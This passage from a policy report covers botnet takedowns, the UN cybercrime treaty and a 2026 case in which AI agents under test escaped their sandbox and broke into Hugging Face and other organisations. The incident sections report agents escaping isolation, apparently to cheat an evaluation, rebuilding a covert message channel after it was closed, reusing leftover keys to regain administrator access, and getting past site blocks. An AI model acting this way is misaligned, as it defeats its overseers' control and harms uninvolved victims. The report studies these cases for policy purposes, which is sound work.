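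But the score only measured whether a machine replied correctly, so a defender's server that followed Sality's rules could score as well as a real infected machine. CrowdStrike's *Inside the Sality Botnet Disruption Operation* (2026) describes how the company used this weakness. Sality checked its peers every 40 minutes without verifying who they were, so CrowdStrike could make infected machines replace the real super peers on their lists with its own servers, called sinkholes. A machine whose list held only sinkholes could no longer receive instructions or new malware.

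CrowdStrike could not contact the machines behind firewalls, which were the large majority. In the larger of Sality's two networks, Rossow and colleagues received replies from 8,244 addresses when they tried to contact machines themselves, but in one day 912,090 addresses contacted a server they had placed in the network. In 2026 the firewalled machines lost their connection to the botnet when they next contacted it. A computer switched off for the summer would have kept its old list until it started again.

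Tillmann Werner of CrowdStrike, who had co-written the *SoK* study, told Reuters that this was the company's most complex botnet takeover. Meanwhile, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted against web domains from which the machines could have downloaded new malware.

American authorities led the operation, with support from Europol and Eurojust. Europol had been helping police find and take down parts of Sality's infrastructure since 2017, nine years before the operation. That is far longer than the 29 months the German police needed for Emotet, although nobody has published how much of that time went into the final plan. The partners held weekly calls in the last few weeks before the operation.

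The U.S. Department of Justice announced no charges with the takedown, and as of 2 September 2026 the authorities had not announced any arrests or named a suspect. CrowdStrike believes the group behind Sality works from Bashkortostan, the Russian region that includes Salavat. Russia took no part in the operation.

### Isolated but still infected

Malware already on the machines keeps running, as Smith points out, so EggJagger may go on redirecting payments until owners act on the Shadowserver Foundation's warnings.

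Removing Sality remotely would be much harder than removing PlugX, which had a built-in command to delete itself. Sality's code sits inside other programs, so a removal tool has to repair or delete each infected program, and a mistake could destroy software the owner needs. Falliere called completely removing such a virus one of the hardest problems in his industry.

The virus may even keep spreading. The versions that Falliere studied stopped infecting files if their list of super peers was empty, so a list full of sinkholes would not stop them. Each newly infected file carries a copy of the list, so machines infected by an isolated machine should be isolated from the start. The isolation lasts only while the defenders keep their servers running. Programs that Sality infected before the action still carry the old lists, and someone may run one years from now.

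### Machines in countries that took no part

The four countries had legal authority only within their borders, but CrowdStrike's servers could isolate an infected machine anywhere as long as it was online, so they could reach nearly the whole network. Smith describes a map by CrowdStrike that shows infected machines on several continents. In 2011, Romania, India and Brazil had the most super peers, and of these only Romania joined the action.

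Sekoia's country-by-country approach to PlugX would have worked badly against Sality, because the infected machines left alone would have kept exchanging instructions. They could also have reconnected some of the isolated machines, because a super peer adds new machines to its list when they contact it.

This method is harder to justify legally. In the invented network at the start, redirecting a domain name changed nothing on the infected machines. But Sality stored its list of super peers on each victim's computer, so replacing the entries meant changing data there, including in countries that had not agreed. The change was tiny and affected only the malware's own settings, but the African Union's objection to remote access would still apply.

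The best defence, which supporters of the Emotet operation also used, is that the machines contacted the defenders' servers and changed their own settings. This argument is strongest for machines behind firewalls, which the defenders could not have contacted first. CrowdStrike, a private company, carried out the isolation in collaboration with the Department of Justice, which further complicates the case. If the department directed the work, the change abroad looks like an act of the American government. If CrowdStrike acted on its own, it risked breaking foreign criminal law, a risk that Sekoia had avoided by asking each government first.

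Isolation looks the most promising of the methods used against botnets so far when some states refuse to help. It requires no arrests or seizures in those states, and the owners of infected computers there lose nothing. Governments that want to rely on it would do better to agree in advance that it is lawful than to hope nobody objects.

### Why the operator could not repair the network

Sality's operator could send new malware to the infected machines but, according to CrowdStrike, could not patch the protocol they used to find each other. Around late 2010, Sality's author fixed a serious flaw in how machines downloaded files by releasing a new version with its own separate network. Two years later, the old network was still more than nine times as large as the new one. The operator would probably not have left most machines on the flawed version if it had been possible to update them all.

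The defenders could therefore take as long as they needed to study the protocol, which stayed the same for years. Defenders might not have that time against an AI agent that could change its own code.

The technique is older. Its best-known use was in May 2014 against GameOver Zeus, a botnet that stole bank logins and spread ransomware. CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014) explains that defenders spread a list of peers they controlled through the network, which locked the machines into a sinkhole. They acted under an American court order. They also had to block a backup channel, since machines that lost contact with their peers could try up to 1,000 new domain names a week. And they had to take the operator's servers offline so he could not regain control in the first few hours. The action isolated more than two million machines, and American prosecutors charged a Russian, Evgeniy Bogachev.

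Researchers had already used the same approach against the spam botnet Kelihos in September 2011 and March 2012. Its operators responded by building new versions, and Krebs on Security reported that one was out within hours of the second takeover. According to CrowdStrike's *Farewell to Kelihos and ZOMBIE SPIDER*, each takeover led to a more robust botnet, until the Department of Justice neutralised the fifth generation in April 2017. CrowdStrike considers the old Sality network irrecoverable, but its operator or anyone else could still write a new virus.

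### Glassworm's four channels

Three months before the Sality action, CrowdStrike had faced operators who did keep changing their malware. The botnet Glassworm had been infecting software developers' computers since at least early 2025 through tools and code packages they downloaded. CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm* (2026) describes how the operators switched programming languages, moved between code-sharing sites, and gave infected machines four ways to receive commands.

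| Channel | What the machines found there | Who could shut it down |
|---|---|---|
| Solana, a public blockchain | Command servers' addresses, in notes attached to transactions | Nobody, by ordinary means |
| BitTorrent, a file-sharing network | Settings for the malware | No single company or state |
| Google Calendar | Parts of web addresses, in the titles of events | Google |
| Rented servers | The malware itself | The hosting companies |

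If defenders had blocked only one channel, the operators could have used another to send the machines new addresses and rebuild the botnet. CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation therefore disrupted all four at once, at 14:00 UTC on 26 May 2026. Every infected machine now contacts an address that CrowdStrike controls. Nobody can delete an entry from a blockchain, so CrowdStrike probably redirected at least the blockchain channel instead of shutting it down.

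Infosecurity Magazine's *CrowdStrike, Google Take Down Glassworm Botnet* calls this an industry effort, and CrowdStrike presents it as a way to stop criminals "without requiring years of judicial process". This speed helps because operators who change their malware every few months can easily outlast a series of requests between governments. The industry-led approach also meant that three private organisations decided when to act and how to redirect other people's computers around the world. They had to find every channel before they acted. A fifth channel, or a new one added by the operators on the morning of 26 May, could have undone the takedown, and an AI agent might be able to add one after a takedown had begun.

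## The UN Convention against Cybercrime

CrowdStrike, Google and the Shadowserver Foundation redirected Glassworm's machines around the world without waiting for an agreement between governments. The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the broadest attempt to reach such an agreement in advance. Any state can join, and the signatories include China, India and Russia, none of which belong to the Budapest Convention. But the treaty is not yet in force, the United States has not signed it, and no article clearly requires a state to shut down a running system.

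### From a Russian draft to a ceremony in Hanoi

Russia presented its first draft in July 2016 at a forum in St Petersburg held under the auspices of its security service, the FSB, according to Meduza. It sent a version to the UN the following year. In 2019 it sponsored a resolution to begin negotiations, with Belarus, Cambodia, China, Iran, Myanmar, Nicaragua, Syria and Venezuela, according to a timeline by the American digital rights group EFF. The General Assembly adopted the resolution that December by 79 votes to 60, with 30 abstentions, as noted in Schjolberg's *Proposal for a UN Convention on Cybercrime*.

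Many Western governments opposed a universal treaty and encouraged other countries to join the Budapest Convention instead. Russia's early text also alarmed many countries because it covered vaguely defined extremism and terrorism offences, according to *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025). Negotiators later removed those offences. Russia objected to the word "cybercrime", although its own 2016 draft had used it. According to Just Security, the treaty's 33-word official title is the resulting compromise.

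Negotiations ended in August 2024. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that Iran called votes to delete several human rights safeguards and lost all of them, and that many countries mainly wanted a way to collect and share electronic evidence. The General Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus on 24 December 2024. FDD (2025), an American think tank critical of the treaty, argues that the United States joined the consensus because it feared it would lose more influence by opposing the treaty. According to the United Nations, 71 states and the European Union signed the treaty in Hanoi on 25 and 26 October 2025.

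### Many signatures, few ratifications

*The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports that by 4 December 2026 the treaty had 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications it needs to enter into force. A signature mainly shows that a government intends to join. The treaty's duties bind a state only once the state has ratified it, usually with its parliament's approval, and the treaty is in force.

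States can sign the convention quickly, but ratification is much slower. Russia's legal news agency, РАПСИ, counted 85 signatories on 23 September 2026 (*Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности подписали 85 государств*, 2026) and 95 five days later (*Еще четыре государства подписали Конвенцию ООН против киберпреступности*, 2026), with India and Norway among the last four. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo expected it to take several years to reach 40 ratifications, and the treaty enters into force only 90 days after that.

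The entry *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, lists the three states that have ratified the convention, with their reservations. A reservation is a statement that a state will not be bound by part of a treaty.

| State | Ratified | Main reservations and declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 4 February 2026 | Not bound by the articles on child sexual abuse material, grooming and intimate images, or by compulsory dispute settlement |
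| Azerbaijan | 15 April 2026 | Treats illegal access as a crime only if the intruder breaches security with dishonest or similar intent, and altering data only if it causes serious harm; not bound by compulsory dispute settlement |
| Vietnam | 17 April 2026 | Will apply the treaty on the basis of agreements with other states and reciprocity; not bound by compulsory dispute settlement |

Russia has signed the convention but not ratified it. In April 2026, Konstantin Kosachev, a deputy speaker of Russia's upper house, told TASS that he expected ratification by the end of the year. Meduza reported in August that the ratification bill would include reservations, whose content was still unknown. In mid-November, РАПСИ's *Переговоры по протоколу к Конвенции против киберпреступности начнутся в январе* (2026) still did not list Russia among the ratifying states.

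Russia could opt out of much of the UN treaty because the treaty, unlike the Budapest Convention, does not restrict reservations to certain articles. The main limit is the general rule in international law that a reservation must not defeat a treaty's purpose.

### What one state can ask of another

Suppose that countries A and B have both ratified the UN treaty, that it is in force, and that they have no other mutual legal assistance treaty. A's police trace an AI agent to a rented server in B. The two countries would then follow the UN treaty's procedure, much of which the negotiators took from the Budapest Convention. The Council of the European Union's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (2025) contains the full text.

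A's police call B's 24/7 contact point under Article 41. The contact point can do what its Budapest counterpart does, and it can also provide data "to avert an emergency", which the Budapest system allows only under the Second Additional Protocol. However, the UN treaty defines an emergency as that protocol does, so an agent that only steals money or copies itself would probably not create one.

Articles 42 and 43, on preserving data and tracing traffic through other countries, closely follow the Budapest Convention, including the 60-day minimum. A then sends a request for mutual legal assistance under Article 40. It can ask B to search the server, seize data, freeze property or provide any other help that B's law permits. B must respond "as soon as possible" and consider any deadline that A suggests and explains, but it does not have to meet that deadline. If A asks B to record the agent's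 traffic in real time, B only has to try to do so.

Article 48 of the UN convention lets states set up joint investigations, either through a standing agreement or case by case. The participating states must agree on terms first, and must fully respect the sovereignty of the state where the investigation takes place. The original Budapest Convention has no such article.

B can refuse on the same broad grounds as under the Budapest Convention, such as harm to its sovereignty or security. It can also refuse if its own law would forbid the same action in a domestic case. The UN convention lacks the Budapest Convention's general exception for political offences, but B need not help if it has substantial grounds to believe that A is pursuing someone for reasons such as their political opinions, religion or ethnic origin.

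*Procedure as Substance in the UN Cybercrime Convention* (Fidler, 2025) argues that the treaty amounts to "a global mutual legal assistance treaty". Its core crimes are similar to those in the Budapest Convention, but Budapest leaves more of the procedure to separate agreements between states. Many countries therefore needed separate agreements with the United States, which has been reluctant to negotiate them. The UN treaty supplies a detailed procedure for any two parties that have no such agreement.

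The convention also broadens jurisdiction by allowing a state to prosecute a listed crime committed abroad if the victim was one of its citizens. An agent with victims in 60 countries could therefore lead to 60 investigations. At least one state could then easily open a case, but the investigators might interfere with each other's work, and the treaty only requires them to consult "as appropriate".

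### Dual criminality and the four-year threshold

Article 40 lets state B refuse to help if the act is not a crime in both states (dual criminality), but B may choose to help anyway. The two states' laws can name or categorize the crime differently, as long as both criminalize the underlying conduct.

This works well for ordinary hacking, because each party must make hacking a crime. It works less well when nobody intended the break-in, since the treaty's hacking offences, like Budapest's, require intent. Azerbaijan's reservations show how the condition could fail even when someone intended the break-in. Suppose a person deliberately releases an agent that installs copies of itself on other people's computers but does no serious harm. This is a crime in a country that punishes any deliberate alteration of data, but it may not be one in Azerbaijan, at least under its laws on data interference,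 so Azerbaijan could decline to help.

States can also exchange electronic evidence of "serious" crimes that are not on the treaty's list, meaning crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years in prison. The Budapest Convention is broader, covering electronic evidence of any crime.

The threshold matters for any country that wants to make it a crime to run a dangerous AI agent recklessly. If the maximum sentence were three years, the treaty's rules on cooperation would not cover the new crime. With a maximum of four years, the country could ask other parties for evidence, although a state without a similar crime could still refuse. Getting another party to preserve data is easier, as under the Budapest Convention, because preservation generally does not require dual criminality.

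### Would B have to stop the agent?

The UN treaty has the same gap as the Budapest Convention. It requires states to give their police the power to remove data at home, but its article on requests from abroad does not mention removal, so B could again send A a copy of the disk and leave the agent running.

Article 34 expressly requires states to take effective steps, as far as their own legal framework allows, to ensure compliance with requests to remove child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. It does not list malware, which makes it harder to argue that the article on seizing data contains an unstated duty to delete an AI agent.

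Article 50, on confiscation, comes closest to such a duty. If A asks, B must take measures to "identify, trace and freeze or seize" equipment used in the listed crimes, so that a court can later confiscate it. Seizing includes taking temporary custody of property, so B's police could take the server away, which would stop that copy of the agent. The article also covers the proceeds of crime, and the treaty defines property to include virtual assets such as cryptocurrency. B could therefore freeze money that the agent had stolen and was using to rent more servers. The Budapest Convention has no comparable article.

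But the usual grounds for refusal also apply to Article 50, and B can refuse if A sends too little evidence or the property is worth very little. The article covers only the treaty's own list of crimes, so a new national crime of recklessness would not qualify, however long its sentence. It also preserves the rights of third parties who acted in good faith. Most computers that a self-copying agent used would probably belong to such third parties, either victims or hosting companies, so confiscation suits a criminal's server or bank account much better than the laptops of 10,000 strangers.

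The convention does not let one state take down a malicious system on another's territory by itself. Article 5 gives states no right to carry out functions abroad that local law reserves for local authorities. The treaty also omits the Budapest Convention article that Russia objected to, which covers obtaining data abroad by consent.

### Is it more inclusive?

The treaty's supporters present it as open to every country. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo report that many people in Africa, Asia and Latin America see the Budapest Convention as European and unrepresentative. Any state can join the UN treaty without an invitation, which some states need to join the Budapest Convention.

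The convention's signatories include Belarus, China, Cuba, India, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela, none of which belongs to the Budapest Convention. Australia, Canada, France and the United Kingdom have also signed, so the treaty could one day connect police forces that now have few formal channels between them.

So far, the UN convention would add very little. Qatar and Vietnam are the only ratifying states outside the older Budapest Convention, which Azerbaijan has already joined. Germany and the Netherlands, whose police did much of the work against Emotet, had not signed the UN convention by spring 2026.

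The absence of the United States is a bigger problem. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo write that most of the data foreign governments want is stored there. They quote an organisation that works against transnational crime as saying that without American participation the treaty's practical value "will be close to zero". That seems too pessimistic for a runaway agent, since Vietnamese police could still seize a server in Vietnam. But if the agent depended on an American cloud provider or AI company, investigators elsewhere would have to use another treaty to get help.

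Joining the UN treaty would probably not make a government act against a system that benefits it. China has signed the treaty, but even after ratifying it, China could refuse a request for help with malware like PlugX, which it allegedly funded, by claiming that helping would harm its security. China would decide for itself whether this was true. Russia could refuse requests about ransomware groups on the same grounds. If Russia refused to extradite a suspect only because he was Russian, it would have to submit the case to its own prosecutors, who might find the evidence too weak.

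A state could challenge another state's refusal more easily under the UN convention than under the Budapest Convention, which requires both sides to agree to arbitration or a court case. Article 63 of the UN convention lets either side demand arbitration. If they have not agreed on how to organise it within six months, either can go to the International Court of Justice. But states may opt out of these provisions, and all three that have ratified the convention did so. The procedure would also be far too slow to stop an agent that was still spreading.

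The treaty is more promising for governments that want to help but lack the legal means than for those that are unwilling to act. According to Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, many countries in the Global South do not have the necessary powers in their own law, and joining the treaty would oblige them to create those powers. This might have helped some of the twelve governments that showed interest in removing PlugX but never did so.

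### Surveillance, safeguards and security research

Rights groups fear that governments will use the treaty against their critics. The listed crimes are fairly narrow, but the duty to share evidence covers any crime punishable by at least four years in prison, and each country sets its own sentences. According to Tech Policy Press, the Global Network Initiative points out that some countries' definitions of cybercrime include online speech. A government could make criticism of its leader punishable by four years in prison and then ask another country for a critic's messages, and dual criminality would not protect the critic if both countries imprison people for such criticism.

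The treaty also requires each party to let its authorities collect traffic data in real time and, for crimes that party considers serious enough, intercept the content of messages. Companies must keep any use of these powers secret. Article 24 requires safeguards such as proportionality and independent review, but leaves much of their content to national law, so a country could formally comply even if its courts approved every police request.

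Supporters defend the treaty's safeguards and its fit with existing agreements. UNODC, the UN crime office, says that the treaty includes human rights safeguards and adapts traditional methods of investigation to computers. Many governments regard its protections as at least equal to those in the Budapest Convention, and Propp and Kennedy-Mayo find that they go further than those in earlier UN treaties on organised crime and corruption. In EU Monitor, the European Commission argues for signing on the grounds that the new treaty is compatible with all three earlier ones. The Council of Europe calls the new treaty a narrow criminal justice treaty with the minimum safeguards needed for cooperation.

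These replies are convincing about what the text says but less so about how it would be used. The articles on political opinions and human rights give a democratic government good grounds to refuse an abusive request. They do little to protect someone whose data is in a country that wants to help the persecutor. The refusal clauses that protect dissidents also let governments protect hackers, so making them stricter would solve one problem and worsen the other.

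Technology companies worry about Article 18, which makes companies liable for taking part in the listed crimes. Propp and Kennedy-Mayo note that the article lacks the Budapest Convention's explicit requirement of criminal intent. In theory, a state could treat a platform that deletes users' posts as illegally interfering with data.

The treaty could also put security researchers at risk, since they often probe systems without the owner's permission to find flaws before criminals do. Pavlova, Rupp and Herpig, in *Die Bekämpfung von Cyberkriminalität*, see dangers in the treaty for both human rights and this kind of research. States may limit the crime of illegal access to people with dishonest or criminal intent, which would protect most researchers, but they do not have to. Some critics argue that the word "criminal", which the Budapest text does not use here, would help governments prosecute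 journalists. Fidler answers that these critics have misread the clause, which only lets a state narrow the offence.

Article 11 excludes tools made for authorised testing, and Article 53 lists recognising researchers' work as a measure states "may" take. This second provision is weak protection because it depends on national law and refers only to research on products, services and customers within the state's own territory. Takedowns rely heavily on researchers whose work crosses borders, like the two at Sekoia who studied PlugX, so laws that deterred such researchers would make the next worm or AI agent harder to stop.

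### When no human intends the crime

The treaty does not mention artificial intelligence, but its wording is meant to fit any technology. It covers a criminal who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers. In that case the agent is a tool, and prosecutors can look for intent in the person who gave the order.

In *The UN cybercrime treaty and AI*, MIT researchers Marotta and Madnick (2025) compared the treaty with more than 70 incidents from 2023 to 2025. They rated the treaty "highly effective" against deepfake scams, which made up a third of the incidents, and "moderately effective" against the malicious use of AI tools, a category that includes autonomous cyberattacks.

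These ratings are weak evidence of how well the treaty would work. The researchers added up scores for how common each type of incident was, how well the treaty covered it, how many countries it affected and how complex it was. The treaty could therefore score higher on a type of crime just because that crime was common or complex. Deepfake scams scored 10 out of 12, even though the treaty's coverage of them scored only two out of three. Most of the incidents also involved people using AI to deceive others, not AI agents acting without orders.

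The paper's legal argument is stronger. Marotta and Madnick point out that the articles on illegal access and fraud assume a human being whose intent a court can establish. When an AI system plans an attack by itself, there may be no such person. They also find that the articles on mutual legal assistance and the 24/7 network give no detail on how states should share and check technical evidence about AI systems, and that no common system for this exists. They recommend annexes or guidance specific to AI, and shared forensic standards.

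Shared standards would help soon after an incident. If one state's police sent another state a copy of an agent's files and logs, the receiving state's experts would need to work out quickly what the agent could do and which other machines it had contacted. To remove the treaty's requirement of intent, states would need a protocol or an amendment, and they cannot propose amendments until five years after the treaty enters into force.

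### The unfinished rules and the planned protocol

A protocol is already on the agenda, but the states have not agreed on how their meetings should work. Negotiators met in Vienna in January 2026 to settle the rules of procedure for the conference that will oversee the treaty. They failed to reach consensus, mainly because of two draft rules on the participation of civil society and other outside groups, according to *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026). The disputes include how long accreditation should last, when these groups may speak, and whether to restrict references to the situation in particular countries. Such a restriction could make it harder to point out at a meeting that a member ignores requests for help.

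The committee's chair said of the failure that cybercriminals were "very happy with the result", according to GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime. Global Partners Digital's *UN Cyber Processes (AHC & UNCC)* still lists the question of access as unresolved ahead of the next formal session.

That session is due to run from 18 to 29 January 2027, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Draft EU submission in view of the formal session* (2026), and is meant to take up the protocol. GI-TOC reported after the failed talks that the protocol would have to wait until the rules were final, so the committee may again spend some of the time on procedure. The General Assembly has asked the committee to negotiate the coverage of additional crimes.

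Anjum and Abdalla describe Russia's draft as covering terrorism, extremism, public disorder, statements about history and the criminal use of AI, with a catch-all clause for other harmful acts committed with computers. China proposes to criminalise the deliberate spread of false information with AI, and to make companies potentially liable if they provide technical support, advertising or payment services that they know, or should know, are being used for crime. Brazil has raised online violence against women and children.

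Digital Watch's *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions* reports that the United States considers a protocol premature because the main treaty is untested. The EU wants evidence of a gap before states add crimes. The United Kingdom would ask whether the treaty is insufficient and whether other agreements already cover the problem. New Zealand argues that a new technology does not by itself justify new obligations.

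Anjum and Abdalla similarly argue that using AI does not turn an old crime into a new one. They are right about fraud and most hacking. A runaway agent is one of the few cases that could pass the British test, because existing crimes fit badly when nobody intended the harm and neither cybercrime treaty clearly requires a state to stop the system. None of the proposals they describe deals with runaway agents. The Russian and Chinese ideas about AI concern people who misuse it. China's "should have known" standard might cover a hosting company that ignored obvious signs of an agent on its servers, but it would only allow the company to be punished afterwards and would not require any government to switch off the servers.

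Even a well-drafted protocol would be years away, because the conference cannot consider one for adoption until the treaty has at least 60 parties. Three have ratified it so far.

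## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to or noticed at the time. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models breaking into an uninvolved organisation from start to finish on their own. Hugging Face stopped the attack before it knew whose agents they were, and neither cybercrime treaty played any known part in ending it.

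### What the agents did

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can break into software. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it uses in its products. It ran the test in an environment designed to have no direct connection to the internet. The agents escaped by exploiting previously unknown software flaws, then broke into Hugging Face using leaked credentials and further flaws, apparently looking for a way to cheat on the test.

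Two models took part. The main one was an internal research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. The other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells in a version with more safeguards.

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine its records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that about 1,200 agents OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. One agent assigned hundreds of tasks to the others. The researchers' counts are approximate because they spent only six days at OpenAI, had to rely on error-prone AI tools to read the records, and did not check OpenAI's own report.

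According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Why Sovereign Infrastructure Is Emerging as the Next Competitive Advantage*, which summarises Hugging Face's technical account, the agents carried out about 17,600 actions. They stole credentials, read an internal database and gained administrative control over several groups of servers.

### Ten days from attack to admission

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

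| Date in July | Event | Time since the attack began |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Agents reach the public internet | 3 days before |
| 11 | Attack on Hugging Face begins | – |
| 13 | Hugging Face has cut the agents off | 2 days |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing who was behind it | 5 days |
| 19 | OpenAI gets an alert about its own network | 8 days |
| 20 | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and tells Hugging Face | 9 days |
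| 21 | OpenAI admits it publicly | 10 days |

Hugging Face took about two days to detect the attack, while OpenAI took eleven days to notice that something was wrong after its agents got out. After that, attribution took a day and disclosure another.

Other accounts give slightly different dates. Covino and colleagues date the escape to around 9 July and OpenAI's discovery to 18 or 19 July. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* cites two people who told Reuters that OpenAI realised on 16 July, after Hugging Face's announcement, that its agent was responsible. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July only as a customer worried about its own data. If Reuters's sources are right, OpenAI knew for four days before it told Hugging Face that its agent was responsible.

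By OpenAI's account, the two companies linked the alert to the attack partly by luck. While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored online, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because of the attack. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might eventually have identified the source without help.

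OpenAI had earlier warnings too. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, an alert led staff to an ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that there was no need to stop it. After the agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI closed their message channel and fixed the flaw behind the break-in. It believed it had solved the problem, but two days later the agents had built a new channel by a different method, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). This was faster than LockBit's leader, who had needed five days to put up new sites.

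### Who stopped the attack

OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face's security team and its AI tools with detecting and stopping the attack. Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials.

Hugging Face may also have been lucky. Wijk and colleagues found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' test runs ended on 12 July, and they do not know why so many ended at once. Hugging Face's success is therefore weak evidence that a company could keep out 700 agents that kept trying.

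OpenAI stopped the tests only after the alert on 19 July. That day, agents running on another internal model found keys that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's network and used them to regain administrator access. The keys still worked after the earlier agents' runs had ended.

### Police, regulators and reporting laws

Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement when it announced it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that the FBI knew of the attack before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. An OpenAI spokesperson later told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. No police force is known to have helped stop the agents. Nobody needed mutual legal assistance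 to reach the two companies, because both are in the United States. OpenAI is based in San Francisco, and NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* places Hugging Face in New York.

Hugging Face's complaint to the police soon raised the question of intent, which is also a weak point of both treaties. The company had reported an unknown attacker, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that it was unclear whether Hugging Face would withdraw the complaint. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, told KQED that the same act, if done deliberately by a foreign state, would probably have led to an indictment or sanctions.

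A group of Republican state attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), and in August Alabama's attorney general sent it a subpoena. These inquiries may establish who was at fault, but they began weeks after the attack ended.

California requires developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. KQED explains that this requirement covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. Covino and colleagues think the incident also falls below the thresholds in Illinois and New York, whose laws do not take effect until January 2027. A 15-day deadline would not have made this case public any sooner, since it runs from discovery and OpenAI publicly disclosed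 the incident two days after its alert.

EU law had gaps as well. The Next Web reported that the EU's AI Office would not gain its enforcement powers until 2 August, and that the responsible unit had 36 people. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says the relevant duties apply only once a developer has put a model on the market, which OpenAI never did with the main model. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, though, so this gap may not cover the whole incident. A European Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. No foreign authority is known to have done more than receive information.

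### Safeguards that got in the victim's way

Hugging Face needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the agents had done. It first tried leading commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained large numbers of real attack commands. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

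Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The analysis then took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, but it does not conclude that commercial models should have no safeguards.

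Switching models in the middle of an attack was manageable for Hugging Face, whose business is hosting AI models, but would probably be harder for a small country's computer emergency team. OpenAI has since given Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for trusted defenders. Similar access for police and emergency teams would be fairly easy to arrange in advance. Covino and colleagues want the American government to arrange such access for its own agencies and for operators of critical infrastructure.

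### The incidents that came to light afterwards

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that its models had broken into three organisations. More cases then came to light, and the programmer Simon Willison collected many of them on his blog under the label "accidental-cyberattacks" (Willison, 2026). Several had happened before July, so Hugging Face was only the first victim to be confirmed.

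| Models | Target | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's | Three organisations | From April | 30 July |
| Meta's | An unnamed company | Not stated | 5 August |
| Mostly Anthropic's, in a British government test | An open-source software project and its maintainers | 25–28 July | 5 August |
| OpenAI's | A little-used German wiki | From May | September |
| OpenAI's | RubyGems, which distributes software packages | May | September |
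| Google's | Three companies | May | 18 September |
| OpenAI's | An Australian government site with Medicare statistics | June | By early October |

Many of these cases involved Irregular, a company that runs security tests for AI developers. It had mistakenly left test environments connected to the internet, and models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI reached outside systems this way. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) identifies the Meta model as Muse Spark 1.1. Irregular told Reuters that Meta's case involved neither an escape nor a sophisticated attack.

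The British case differed from the others because the AI Security Institute had deliberately given the agents internet access. The institute found 19 instances of unauthorised action in 122 test attempts and believes none caused real harm.

The ten days from attack to admission in the Hugging Face case now look short compared with disclosures by Anthropic and Google. Two of Anthropic's three victims had noticed nothing until the company contacted them, and it was still trying to reach the third. Google had known about its cases since July but disclosed them only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. Google argued that its model had done no harm and had stopped after identifying the systems as real. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI says the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour. A reporting law with a lower threshold than California's would have made more difference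 in the Anthropic and Google cases than in the Hugging Face case.

Two of the targets were outside the United States. An OpenAI agent researching medicine spending got past repeated blocks and entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare site, according to the AI Incident Database. OpenAI notified the Australian government.

Agents had been leaving each other messages on the German wiki. Fortune (2026) reports that when moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page. The activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers who uncovered the case concluded that OpenAI had probably shut the agents down. German police could have seized the wiki's server, but the agents were not running on it, and the company that could switch them off was in California.

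### Dangerous autonomy or a badly built test

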